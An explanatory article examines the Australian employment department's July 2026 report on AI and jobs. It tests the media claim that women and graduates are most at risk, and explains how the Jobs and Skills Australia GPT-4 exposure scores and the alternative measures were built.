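# Are women and graduates most at risk from AI in Australia? The government's July 2026 report and its evidence

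## What is the report, and what did it conclude?

*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a study by the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), examines whether generative AI has begun to affect employment in Australia. Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text, computer code or images in response to a written request. The department's economists tracked employment in each occupation up to February 2026 and made no forecast. One of the study's tables shows that women and university graduates make up a larger share of workers in the occupations most exposed to automation by AI than in the least exposed, but the department did not set out to measure which groups are most at risk of losing their jobs.

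The department's Office of the Chief Economist wrote the report, which came out on 8 July 2026. The department commissioned it to develop a framework for monitoring AI's impact on the labour market, according to DEWR's *The AI and employment in Australia report*, a short page that accompanies the full text. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, called the report the first government report of its kind. It followed job cuts at Australian software firms, including Atlassian and WiseTech, in which the site thought AI coding tools had probably played a part. The department intends to repeat the analysis every quarter, but could not start before late 2026 because the Australian Bureau of Statistics was changing its Labour Force Survey, which supplies most of the data, and the list of occupations the survey uses.

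### One question and three kinds of evidence

The department mainly asked whether occupations more exposed to AI have added jobs more slowly than the rest since generative AI tools reached the public in late 2022. It used 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the line between "before" and "after", but nothing else in the method is specific to ChatGPT.

The report draws on descriptive indicators, a statistical model and robustness tests. The indicators are mostly ordinary labour market series, such as the unemployment rate, the hiring rate and the number of job advertisements. The economists compared each with its level in November 2022 and, where the data allowed, with its usual range in the decade before COVID-19. Some of these series require no judgement about which jobs AI can do, which makes them a useful check because the exposure scores might be wrong. For instance,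 if AI were pushing large numbers of people out of work, the mix of occupations in the economy should be changing faster than usual, whichever occupations were shrinking.

The model uses quarterly employment figures for 355 occupations from February 2015 to February 2026. It tests whether the relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment growth changed after ChatGPT's release. Simply comparing exposed and unexposed jobs would not be enough, because many exposed jobs are clerical and had already been falling behind for years. If exposed occupations lagged by the same margin in 2018 and 2025, the model does not count that lag as an effect of AI. The robustness tests check whether the result holds with other defensible choices, such as a different measure of exposure or different dates.

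### What the department found, and what it left out

The department found no evidence of broad upheaval in the labour market. Overall conditions were strong by historical standards, young people's outcomes had mostly held up, and the mix of occupations was not changing unusually fast. But the more exposed occupations had grown more slowly. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment rose by 5.6% in the most-exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% in the least-exposed fifth. The department also estimated that, by February 2026, employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure was about 2% below its pre-ChatGPT path (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). Neither figure means that exposed occupations as a group have shrunk. The 2% estimate weakens or disappears under some alternative modelling choices, and the department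 described its results as suggestive.

Many common worries about AI and work fall outside these results. The department did not study wages, productivity, job quality, the intensity of work, or other technologies such as self-driving vehicles. Wages tend to adjust slowly, so any effect on pay would probably show up later than an effect on jobs. The department also did not use data on which firms have adopted AI, so it cannot tell an occupation in which nobody uses the tools from one in which everybody does.

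The department examined outcomes separately for only one demographic group, young people. There are two reasons to expect AI to affect them first. Employers facing a change tend to cut hiring before they cut staff, and young people are more likely to be looking for a first job. Language models have also learned what is in textbooks but have much less of the know-how that people gain through years of practice, so they substitute more easily for beginners than for experienced workers. The department did not compare how men and women had fared since ChatGPT's release.

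### Exposure, automation and augmentation

Exposure is the degree to which generative AI could do an occupation's tasks. Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA), a government agency, produced the exposure scores by asking a language model to rate how far generative AI could automate each task. A high score does not mean that any employer has automated the work or that the job will disappear.

AI automates a task when it does the task in place of a worker, and augments it when it helps the worker do it better or faster. A system that answers the phone automates one of a receptionist's tasks, while a receptionist who uses AI to draft clearer letters has a task augmented. The scores behind DEWR's main results cover only automation. DEWR notes that JSA thought current technology might offer far more scope for augmentation. Which of the two happens depends partly on what developers choose to build. In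 a remark reproduced by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, complained that companies market AI agents as replacements for people, which he called "a losing proposition". He said they should design agents to improve what people can do.

For its descriptive comparisons, the department ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five equal groups of roughly 70 occupations. The largest occupations in the most-exposed group include general clerks, retail managers, programmers, accountants and receptionists. The least-exposed group includes aged and disabled carers, electricians, truck drivers and child carers. Because occupations vary greatly in size, the groups employ very different numbers of people. The most-exposed group employs more than a quarter of all Australian workers.

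### Why theory cannot settle the net effect

To think about how a new technology changes employment, the department borrowed a framework that Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo published in 2019. It separates three effects:

- **Displacement.** Machines take over tasks that people used to do, and firms need fewer workers for them.
- **Productivity.** Each hour of work yields more, which raises the demand for labour in the tasks that machines have not taken over.
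- **Reinstatement.** The technology creates new tasks at which people are better than machines.

The first effect lowers employment and the other two raise it. An X-ray clinic illustrates why nobody can know the net effect in advance. In an example reported by the South Korean outlet Digital Today in May 2026, Acemoglu said that an X-ray technician handles 30 different tasks, so software that performs some of them does not perform the whole job. As a hypothetical, if those tasks took equal time and AI took over six of them, each scan would need a fifth less of a technician's time. A clinic with ten technicians could then perform the same number of scans with eight.

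But scans have also become cheaper to provide. If the lower cost brings in 25% more patients, the clinic needs all ten technicians again, because 24 units multiplied by 1.25 is 30. If patient numbers rise by more than that, it hires more technicians. Suppose the software also creates a new task, checking its output, which takes a technician one unit of time per scan. The technician's share rises to 25 units, and a 20% increase in patients is enough to keep everybody employed. Whether the clinic ends up with eight technicians, ten or twelve depends on how many more scans people want at the lower price and how much new work the software creates. Neither can be worked out from an exposure score, which records little more than the fact that AI can do six of the 30 tasks.

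Patients or insurers who save money on scans will also spend it on other things, which supports jobs outside the clinic. DEWR cites research by the economists Borland and Coelli, who found that higher productivity and new tasks for workers had consistently offset the displacement caused by past technological change in Australia. This doesn't guarantee the same outcome for AI, which may improve much faster than earlier technologies did.

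Under this framework, a small fall in employment, or none, could mean that firms have barely begun to use AI, that the tools are not yet good enough, or that displacement is occurring but other effects have offset it. These explanations have quite different implications for the next few years, and the department acknowledged that it cannot tell them apart with its data.

### How far apart the experts are

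DEWR illustrated the uncertainty with two forecasts. The optimistic one came from Acemoglu, who expected AI to heavily affect only 5% of jobs over the following ten years, in remarks Bloomberg published in October 2024. The pessimistic one came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Both remarks were more than a year old when the report appeared, so either man may have changed his view.

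Acemoglu's central forecast has hardly changed. In April 2026 he rejected the idea that widespread automation would arrive within a few years, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*, and in May he told interviewers that his view had not changed much in two years. When Fortune (2026) asked him in June about talk of AI automating every job, he said, "People are saying such stupid things." In an essay published in July, which 虎嗅网 (2026) ran in Chinese translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, he estimated that AI could fully replace under 5% of work within ten years. This is not quite the same measure as jobs "heavily affected", but it reflects the same outlook. He argues that a technology can work long before it changes workplaces. He pointed out that speech recognition software had reached 95% accuracy by 1997, but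 consumers got almost nothing from it for the next two decades.

In October 2026, though, Acemoglu began to sound more pessimistic. After the American television programme 60 Minutes broadcast CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, its newsletter listed him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade if the current course continues, as quoted in the summary *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026). Tripling June's US rate of 4.2% would take it to nearly 13%, which is within Amodei's range but on a slower timetable. Two weeks later Acemoglu told the German magazine Der Spiegel that if the industry came even close to superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, there would be no labour market left beyond a few kinds of work. He thought the threat could emerge within ten years. The headline of the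 Russian state news agency's account, РИА Новости's *Нобелевский лауреат предрек уничтожение рынка труда из-за ИИ* (2026), presents this as a flat prediction, but the quoted remark is conditional. The remark is consistent with his July estimate only if he considers near-superintelligence within the decade possible but unlikely, and neither account gives his odds.

Amodei's view has shifted back and forth, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 Amodei repeated the warning in an essay, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was stressing the productivity effect: if AI automates 90% of a job, people move into the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he returned to the darker view and suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. He does not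 appear to have withdrawn the original figures. In September Anthropic set out three scenarios for the US job market. Jassem (2026) took the headline of *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* from a scenario in which that share is lost within four years. That scenario covers all white-collar jobs, not just entry-level ones, and is not a forecast, so it neither confirms nor revises what Amodei said in 2025.

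The most direct challenge to Amodei came from inside Anthropic. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market so far and did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. He also observed that Claude did not handle every task of any job in the US government's occupational database. Acemoglu made the same point with his example of the X-ray technician, while McCrory based his on usage data. Lichtenberg concluded from this that Amodei was wrong. McCrory's findings do count against the idea that AI is already replacing workers wholesale, but Amodei's five years run to May 2030, and McCrory was looking only a year ahead.

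The Australian figures cannot show which of the two men is right either. DEWR observed that its estimate of about 2% is much smaller than some public predictions of job losses. That is true, but the estimate compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while Amodei was talking about unemployment across a whole economy. A loss that hit every occupation equally would barely show up in the department's model.

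## Does the report say that women and graduates are most at risk?

No, DEWR found that women and graduates hold a larger share of jobs in the most-exposed occupations than in the least-exposed ones, but it did not rank groups by their risk of losing work. The claim that they are most at risk comes from news coverage, most plainly from Global Government Forum (2026), which ran a headline that the department's report "warns women and graduates most at risk of losing jobs to AI".

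Other outlets took nearly the opposite message from the same report. MLex published *Australian report finds no broad AI-disruption to jobs market* (2026) on the day the report came out, and Information Age ran *AI not causing mass layoffs in Australia says govt*. McNamara (2026), in *Replacement or expansion*, called the picture reassuring, "at least for now". These writers were summarising what had happened to employment. The claim about women and graduates rests mainly on a table of who works in which occupations, which the department put in its introduction, before it examined any employment trends.

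### The table behind the headline

For each of the five exposure groups, the department listed the make-up of the workforce by sex, education, age and country of birth, averaged over the four quarters to November 2025. These are the columns that matter here:

| Exposure group | Men | Graduates | Aged 15–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed | 69.5% | 14.9% | 17.4% |
| Second least exposed | 52.5% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
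| Middle | 47.6% | 58.0% | 9.8% |
| Second most exposed | 49.5% | 41.9% | 16.4% |
| Most exposed | 43.7% | 43.7% | 11.4% |
| All workers | 51.9% | 38.6% | 15.3% |

Men and graduates each make up 43.7% of the most-exposed group, which is a coincidence.

The department's heading for the table compares the most-exposed group with the least-exposed. That comparison is accurate, but it makes the most-exposed group look more unusual than it is. Men's share of the most-exposed group is 25.8 percentage points lower than their share of the least-exposed group, but only 8.2 points lower than their share of the whole workforce. The other 17.6 points arise because the least-exposed group, which includes electricians, truck drivers, carpenters and plumbers, is so heavily male. Graduates' share of the most-exposed group is 28.8 points higher than their share of the least-exposed group, but only 5.1 points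 higher than their share of the whole workforce. The clearest pattern in the table is that men and people without degrees dominate the least-exposed occupations.

The share of graduates peaks in the middle exposure group, at 58.0%, rather than rising steadily with exposure, because that group includes registered nurses, school teachers, solicitors and general practitioners. The most-exposed group includes accountants and programmers, but also receptionists, general clerks and checkout operators, and 56.3% of its workers have no degree. The ranking depends on how researchers score occupations, and one alternative measure the department tried ranks professional jobs higher.

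### What share of women and graduates work in exposed occupations?

The table gives the share of exposed workers who are women. Judging women's risk requires the share of women who work in exposed occupations. The department did not publish that figure, but its other numbers are enough to calculate it. In February 2026 the most-exposed group made up 27.0% of all employment and the middle group 21.4%. The least-exposed group was 7.4 points smaller than the most-exposed, at 19.6%.

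In a group of 1,000 workers that matches the national averages, 481 are women, 519 are men, and 270 work in the most-exposed fifth of occupations. Women make up 56.3% of those 270, or 152 people. So 152 of the 481 women, about 32%, work in the most-exposed occupations, compared with 118 of the 519 men, about 23%.

The same method works for education. Of the 1,000 workers, 386 are graduates and 614 are not. The most-exposed group contains 118 of the graduates (about 31%) and 152 of the others (about 25%). The middle group contains 124 of the graduates (about 32%). Graduates are therefore about as likely to work in a middling occupation as in a highly exposed one, even though the middle group has only 214 workers, compared with 270 in the most-exposed group.

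| Share of each group working in: | Most-exposed fifth | Middle fifth | Least-exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% | 23% | 12% |
| Men | 23% | 20% | 26% |
| Graduates | 31% | 32% | 8% |
| Non-graduates | 25% | 15% | 27% |
| Workers aged 15–24 | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| All workers | 27% | 21% | 20% |

The department did not publish these percentages, which are calculated from its figures. The remaining workers in each row belong to the other two groups. The data on each group's make-up are averages for the year to November 2025, while the data on its size are for February 2026. This mismatch should matter little, because the most-exposed group's share of employment fell by only 1.7 percentage points in the 11 years to February 2026.

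Women are about 1.4 times as likely as men to work in the most-exposed fifth, and less than half as likely to work in the least-exposed fifth. Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women’s workforce participation rate*, an opinion piece published the day the report came out, made a stronger claim, that women are "far more likely than men" to be in jobs at risk. The gap is substantial, but more than two-thirds of women work outside the most-exposed fifth. The gap between graduates and everyone else is smaller, at about six percentage points.

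The table reports exposure by sex and by education separately, so it cannot show whether women with degrees are more exposed than women without them, or whether the two patterns largely concern the same people.

### Why the department did not study women separately

The department's main comment on women is one sentence in a section on what it did not measure. It wrote that women "are thought to be susceptible" because they disproportionately work in exposed occupations, "not because they are inherently more susceptible". Global Government Forum quoted the explanation about occupations but left out the clause that followed. The business group CCIWA's *AI yet to disrupt jobs, but exposed occupations soften* covered this better, saying that the department had examined demographics only by age and had merely mentioned women.

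The missing half explains why the department did not follow women's employment separately. If AI harms women only through the occupations they hold, the harm should appear first in figures for those occupations. A fall in demand for receptionists would show up in the number of receptionists, whatever their sex. The department therefore expected any effect on women to be "downstream of occupation-level trends". Sample size was also a problem, because its employment data come from a survey, and dividing hundreds of occupations further by personal characteristics leaves too few respondents for detailed analysis. The department listed comparisons between demographic groups as possible future work and suggested that payroll records from the tax office would make them easier.

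This reasoning assumes that a man and a woman in the same occupation face the same risk, which the department did not test. Every general clerk gets the same exposure score, although two clerks may do quite different work. Women's Agenda suggested that firms cutting jobs may first let go of people who cannot always be in the office or available after hours. It gave no data, but if it is right, women could lose more jobs than expected from their occupations alone.

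The average could also hide a difference between women and men. The most-exposed group includes both receptionists, of whom 95% are women according to Women's Agenda, and software programmers, of whom 17% are. Employment of programmers grew by 25% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 5.6% for the group as a whole, so women in the group may have fared worse than the average suggests. The report doesn't give separate figures for men and women, so readers can't tell from it whether they did.

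### Graduates and young graduates

News reports often failed to distinguish recent graduates from everyone with a degree. The table covers everyone with a degree, from a 22-year-old in a first job to a 55-year-old accountant. Workers under 25 make up 15.3% of the workforce and graduates 38.6%, so even if every worker under 25 had a degree, most graduates would still be 25 or older.

The department is concerned about young people because they rely on new hiring and lack experience. Neither reason depends on their working in exposed occupations, and on the whole they don't. Many are waiters, kitchenhands and baristas, who are in the second-least-exposed group. Only about 20% of workers aged 15 to 24 are in the most-exposed fifth, compared with 27% of all workers. Judging risk by exposure, as the headline does, would suggest that young people are relatively safe, but they are the only group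 the department singled out for study.

The risk to women, as the department described it, comes from the occupations they work in, while the risk to young people comes from being new to an occupation. A young graduate starting as an accountant may face both risks, but an experienced nurse with a degree is not unusually exposed to either.

Global Government Forum named graduates in its headline but gave no figures for degree-holders. The most relevant material it included was the department's argument about young people's lack of experience. CCIWA grouped "young and graduate workers" together as among the most AI-exposed workers. If exposure means the scores used in the report, this is wrong for young workers as a whole. CCIWA also misreported the department's statement that the unemployment rate of graduates aged 20 to 24, which was 5.4% in February 2026, was lower than at any time in the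 five years before COVID-19. It described the 5.4% rate as the lowest point in those five years.

The government's publicity also blurred the distinction. DEWR's *Australia’s labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI*, a media release published under Employment Minister Amanda Rishworth's name, described young people and graduates as "often seen as most at risk from automation". The later headline used similar wording, but the release used the phrase to introduce the good news that jobs growth for both groups had been resilient. The release did not mention women. For its evidence on jobs growth, the department compared everyone aged 20 to 24 with everyone aged 25 and over. For young graduates, it looked instead at unemployment and how many had found degree-level work.

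Graduates as a whole do not seem to be in trouble. The unemployment rate for graduates aged 25 and over was 2.7 percentage points below the rate for young graduates, which puts it at about 2.7%, compared with 4.2% for the whole labour force. The older graduates' rate was low long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how AI will affect them, but it does show that treating new graduates' problems as those of everyone with a degree would be misleading.

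### From "over-represented" to "most at risk"

The mildest form of the claim, that women and graduates are over-represented in the most-exposed occupations, is true. Women's share of the most-exposed group is about 1.17 times their share of the workforce, and for graduates the ratio is 1.13. The body of The Daily Aus' *Women, uni grads' jobs at highest risk of AI automation* makes a similar claim, describing exposed occupations as more likely to be held by women and people with university qualifications. The article's opening sentence goes much further, presenting them as the people "most likely to have their jobs automated".

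"Most" is harder to justify than "more". The department never ranked demographic groups, though "most" has some basis if women and graduates are compared only with the other broad categories in its table. About 28% of workers born overseas are in the most-exposed fifth, as are about the same share of workers aged 25 and over, and the shares for women and graduates are slightly higher. But the table has no breakdown by income, region or industry, and all these categories are crude compared with occupation, since every receptionist is in the most-exposed fifth, including the few who are men.

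Global Government Forum was more careful in its opening sentence than in its headline. It described occupations typically held by women and graduates, not the people themselves, as "among" those most at risk. However, its examples of these occupations included accountancy, where women hold only 52% of jobs by Women's Agenda's count.

Inferring job losses from exposure is the larger leap, because exposure concerns only what AI could do. The department quoted other researchers' warning that exposure measures "do not offer a prediction about which jobs will be displaced". But Women's Agenda described the report as the government's first outline of the occupations "most likely to be displaced by AI".

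The employment figures do not show that people in the most-exposed group are the most likely to lose work. Employment in that group rose, though more slowly than elsewhere, and the department could not establish that AI was the reason. In November 2025, the unemployment rate among people whose last job was in the most-exposed group was 0.2 percentage points lower than among people from the least-exposed group. The difference had averaged 1.7 points in the decade before COVID-19, so conditions for people from the most-exposed group had worsened in relative terms.

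Women's Agenda had a fair objection to reading the report as reassurance. The data stop in February 2026, and the piece argued that employers had since moved quickly from drafting tools to AI agents that can complete multi-step work such as invoice matching and expense auditing. The department also warned that its exposure scores could become out of date if AI advanced rapidly. These are good reasons to keep watching women's employment. But the department described the workforce in 2025 and made no forecast, although the word "warns" in Global Government Forum's headline implies one.

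The claim is easier to defend in a conditional form. If AI eliminated 10% of jobs in the most-exposed occupations and none elsewhere, with the losses spread evenly across workers in those occupations, about 3.2% of employed women would lose their jobs, compared with 2.3% of men. So would about 3.1% of graduates and 2.5% of non-graduates. Of every 27 people who lost their jobs, about 15 would be women. The number without a degree would also be about 15, because non-graduates are still the majority in the most-exposed occupations.

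## How is an occupation's exposure to AI measured?

Every comparison DEWR made between more and less exposed jobs depends on scores that Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) had published the year before. According to the technical notes to *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), JSA took the official list of tasks for each occupation, had the language model GPT-4 score how far AI could automate each task, and averaged the results. The scores are therefore GPT-4's estimates from written job descriptions, not observations of people at work.

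### From a list of tasks to a score

The tasks come from the Australian and New Zealand Standard Classification of Occupations (ANZSCO), which describes each occupation in a few short phrases. JSA gave GPT-4 the name of the occupation and one task at a time, and asked for "a score of potential automation with GPT Technology" between 0 and 1. In a separate prompt, it asked for a score for augmentation, which it defined as a gain in productivity or quality "without reducing the amount of labour required". The automation prompt did not define automation, and JSA did not specify what a score of 0.5 would mean. JSA used the model's settings to limit random variation in the answers, then averaged each occupation's task scores with equal weight.

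JSA's published example is the manager of a child care centre:

| Task | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Directing and supervising child carers | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Keeping the centre safe | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Providing care for children | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Complying with government requirements | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Developing programs for children | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Liaising with parents | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recruiting and developing staff | 0.3 | 0.7 |
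| Maintaining records and accounts | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.31** | **0.65** |

The eight automation scores add up to 2.5, an average of 0.31. Record-keeping accounts for more than a quarter of the total, and the other seven tasks average 0.26.

### Where the method came from

JSA borrowed the approach from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The ILO's researchers had built on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of American jobs by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which rated tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. As Anthropic describes the scale, a task scores 1 if a language model can do this alone, 0.5 if it needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. The scale does not distinguish between replacing a worker and helping one.

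Later in 2023, Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond of the ILO applied the idea to automation specifically. They had GPT-4 list each occupation's tasks and score each one for its potential for automation. They inferred augmentation from the spread of these scores, reasoning that someone whose job mixes tasks AI can do with tasks it can't is likely to keep the job and get help from AI.

JSA scored augmentation directly and replaced the AI-written task lists with those of the Australian Bureau of Statistics. Using the Bureau's lists removes a source of error, because a model that both writes and scores the tasks can make mistakes at either step. But it also ties the scores to old job descriptions, since JSA used a version of ANZSCO last updated in 2013. JSA chose that version because most labour market data still followed it.

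### Which occupations score high and low

An occupation could score anywhere from 0 to 1, but the actual scores run from 0.10 to 0.81. Fair Work Mate's *What Jobs Will AI Replace in Australia?*, a page on a workplace-advice site, lists many of them and puts the average at 0.35. The last column of the table below adds each occupation's group in DEWR's ranking.

| Occupation | Automation | Augmentation | Exposure group |
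|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard operators | 0.81 | 0.76 | Most exposed |
| Telemarketers | 0.81 | 0.76 | Most exposed |
| General clerks | 0.71 | 0.68 | Most exposed |
| Accountants | 0.54 | 0.73 | Most exposed |
| Solicitors | 0.34 | 0.61 | Middle |
| Registered nurses | 0.30 | 0.67 | Middle |
| Electricians | 0.16 | 0.57 | Least exposed |
| Wall and floor tilers | 0.12 | 0.63 | Least exposed |
| Domestic cleaners | 0.10 | 0.42 | Least exposed |

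Concreters, handypersons and slaughterers share the lowest score with domestic cleaners.

DEWR also averaged the scores by type of work. Routine cognitive jobs, such as receptionist, average 0.56, and non-routine cognitive jobs, such as manager or economist, average 0.39. The averages for manual work are 0.26 for non-routine jobs, such as cook, and 0.23 for routine ones, such as forklift driver. Whether a job is routine therefore makes a large difference to the average score in cognitive work but little difference in manual work. A forklift driver's work may be predictable enough to automate, but that would take a machine that can move pallets, and generative AI produces text, code and images.

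Jobs and Skills Australia intended the scores for comparing tasks and occupations with one another, so a score of 0.35 does not mean that AI could do 35% of a job. When the agency needed actual shares for a model of the economy, it assumed that AI would automate 13% of tasks on average.

JSA calls a score of 0.7 or more "high" and anything below 0.5 "low" or "very low". By that standard, about 4% of workers are in highly automatable occupations and 79% are in the low bands. Based on Fair Work Mate's employment figures, general clerks make up about half of the workers in the high band.

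DEWR's most-exposed fifth is a much broader category. It covers 27% of workers, but only about 21% are in occupations that score 0.5 or more, so it must include some jobs that JSA rates low. One example is retail manager, the second-largest occupation in the group. When a news report places women in the "most exposed" jobs, that phrase therefore includes retail managers as well as people who type up records.

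### Does AI have more scope to help than to replace?

JSA's main conclusion was that generative AI is more likely to augment work than to automate it. Nearly half of all workers are in occupations with a low automation score and a medium augmentation score, and 87% are in occupations that score at least 0.5 for augmentation. Professional and other highly skilled jobs have the most potential for augmentation, while clerical jobs, which are lower on the skill scale, have the most potential for automation. Eight of the 15 most automatable occupations in Fair Work Mate's table, including general clerks and call centre workers, score higher for automation than for augmentation.

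The gap between the automation and augmentation scores is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4 apparently gave generous augmentation scores to almost every occupation. Wall and floor tilers score 0.63 for augmentation, more than solicitors, though it is hard to see how a language model could help more with laying tiles than with drafting contracts. Slaughterers score 0.31, three times their automation score. The two prompts also defined their subjects differently, so there is little reason to think that 0.6 means the same on both scales. The ranking of occupations within each scale is more informative than the gap between the two scores.

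A high augmentation score does not mean that a job is safe either. As JSA pointed out, much depends on whether the firm can sell the extra output, as it did for the X-ray clinic.

### Measuring abilities, or actual use

Any set of exposure scores is open to dispute, so DEWR repeated its statistical analysis with two alternative sets. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the older one in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They used an online survey to measure how closely ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games, related to 52 human abilities. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities closely related to those applications.

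Several earlier Australian reports had used Felten's approach, and JSA considered it before choosing the ILO's. One objection was that Felten's index does not distinguish between automation and augmentation. It also gives higher scores to jobs that involve a lot of language. In JSA's comparison, judicial and legal professionals scored 92 out of 100 under Felten's method and 34 under JSA's own. Felten's method also scored judges and barristers higher than court clerks, which is sensible if the aim is to find work to which AI is relevant, but strange if it is to find work that AI could take over.

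Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic built a newer alternative, "observed exposure", from records of how people use Claude. They counted a task as covered only if Eloundou's scale rated it feasible for a language model and people used Claude for it often enough at work. They gave full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use that assisted a person. They then averaged the results for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more time.

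Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations with no coverage. Use was also well below what seemed possible. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. The researchers found no use of Claude for authorising repeat prescriptions, for example, although the task was feasible.

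Records of use avoid the need to guess what AI can do, but they depend on who the customers are. Claude is especially popular for writing code, and the data don't capture a firm that automates its call centre with a competitor's product. The measure has modest independent support, though from forecasts rather than actual job losses. For every ten percentage points of extra coverage, the US government's projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower, whereas Eloundou's scores alone showed no such relationship.

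DEWR converted both American measures to Australian occupations. These were the top five under each:

| Measure | Five most exposed occupations, highest first |
|---|---|
| JSA | Keyboard operators; telemarketers; filing clerks; human resource clerks; call centre workers |
| Felten | Actuaries and statisticians; purchasing and logistics clerks; accountants; auditors and company secretaries; psychologists |
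| Anthropic | Call centre workers; keyboard operators; sales representatives; programmers; ICT support technicians |

Keyboard operators and call centre workers appear on both JSA's list and Anthropic's, but Felten's list has no occupations in common with either. Psychologists rank high in Felten's index because they listen, reason and write, which are close to a language model's abilities, even if no client would accept software as a replacement. JSA's method ranks clerical jobs high because it is based on tasks that AI could do in place of a person. Programmers are in Anthropic's top five because they use Claude heavily, which doesn't establish that they are losing work to it.

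Some of the differences may come from applying American scores to Australian occupations. The two countries' occupations do not match one to one, so DEWR averaged the scores wherever several American occupations corresponded to one Australian occupation. This may be why programmers, who ranked first in the American data, rank fourth in DEWR's. DEWR also had no Felten score for 88 of its 355 occupations and no Anthropic score for 91.

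The choice of measure affects the department's main result, because only JSA's scores produce a statistically significant slowdown in employment. It also affects who appears at risk. Felten's index ranks professional jobs higher, which would tend to make graduates look more exposed. Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees made up 17.4% of the most-exposed quarter of American workers, compared with 4.5% of those with no exposure.

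### How good are JSA's scores?

JSA had no record of which tasks AI had taken over, so it compared its scores with public opinions of each occupation's prospects on a website, Will Robots Take My Job. The correlation was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation for Felten's scores was lower, at -0.125, which JSA took as support for its choice. But a correlation of 0.25 means that one set of scores accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, and popular opinion is a poor standard anyway. JSA also consulted its advisers and the ILO, which noted that the method was consistent with its own. Their agreement is reassuring about the procedure but cannot confirm the individual scores.

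GPT-4 could have overestimated or underestimated exposure. JSA expected it to overstate what technology can do and leave out practical obstacles. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and AI can now do much more, so its ratings may be too low. Older automation forecasts have the same problem. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes renewed concern that they understate the range of occupations exposed.

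The scores also assume that every employer adopts AI to its full potential. Law, custom and customers' preferences will prevent some of that. For example, JSA said that nobody is likely to automate the delivery of a legal judgment or sensitive news. Merola, Ernst and colleagues, in a 2026 research brief for the ILO, warn that exposure indicators take "a static view of tasks" and leave out whether automation would be profitable. Anthropic's researchers noted that an earlier attempt to identify jobs that firms could move offshore classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy growth.

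A more technical weakness is that the score weights every task equally. JSA gave the example of a surgeon, whose score could stay low even if AI transformed surgery itself, because surgery is only one task on the list. If record-keeping took up half the child care manager's time, and the other seven tasks shared the rest equally, the manager's automation score would rise from 0.31 to 0.48. If record-keeping took up 5%, the score would fall to 0.28. When JSA weighted tasks by the time they take, using data from another Australian classification, it found no considerable differences overall. Equal weighting is therefore a minor concern when comparing hundreds of occupations, but a good reason not to rely on the score of any single one.

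Averaging also hides how much scores vary between an occupation's tasks, which may matter for jobs. An occupation scores 0.5 if AI could fully automate half its tasks and none of the rest, or if it could half-automate all of them. In the first case, the worker might spend the saved time on the remaining tasks, while in the second, every task would still need a person. JSA calculated the spread of task scores within each occupation, but DEWR's comparisons use only the average.

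### Has better AI changed the ranking?

DEWR argued that using scores from a 2023 model to study the 2026 job market is a problem only if AI has improved unevenly, changing how occupations rank. This is correct for the comparison of fifths. If better AI raised every occupation's score by 0.1, the top fifth would still contain the same 70 or so occupations. More capable AI might have a larger effect on those jobs, but the department would still be studying the right occupations.

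The statistical model depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. If three occupations score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, adding 0.2 to each score doesn't change the model's inputs, because the model measures every score relative to the average. But if only the middle score rises, to 0.55, that occupation moves from average exposure to more than half a standard deviation above average, even though the order stays the same.

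AI improved rapidly during 2026 in software, mathematics and multi-step work by agents. The gains in software and mathematics have probably moved few occupations into a different fifth. Programmers score 0.63, and actuaries, mathematicians and statisticians score 0.58. Both groups score above accountants, who are already in the most-exposed fifth, so neither can move to a higher one. A new score for programmers could still affect the model, because programming is a large occupation whose employment has grown by 25% since ChatGPT's release. Ranking it alongside keyboard operators would weaken any link between exposure and slow growth.

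AI agents are harder to assess. In 2025 Jobs and Skills Australia thought they were most likely to automate structured, predictable, low-risk tasks, many of which already had high scores, and that complex work would continue to need people. If so, the ranking of occupations should change little. But keyboard operators already score 0.81, so solicitors, at 0.34, and university lecturers, at 0.43, could rise much further than they could. Scores in the middle of the ranking are also close together. Raising the score of one of an occupation's eight tasks from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 0.05 to the occupation's score, which is more than the gap between nurses and solicitors.

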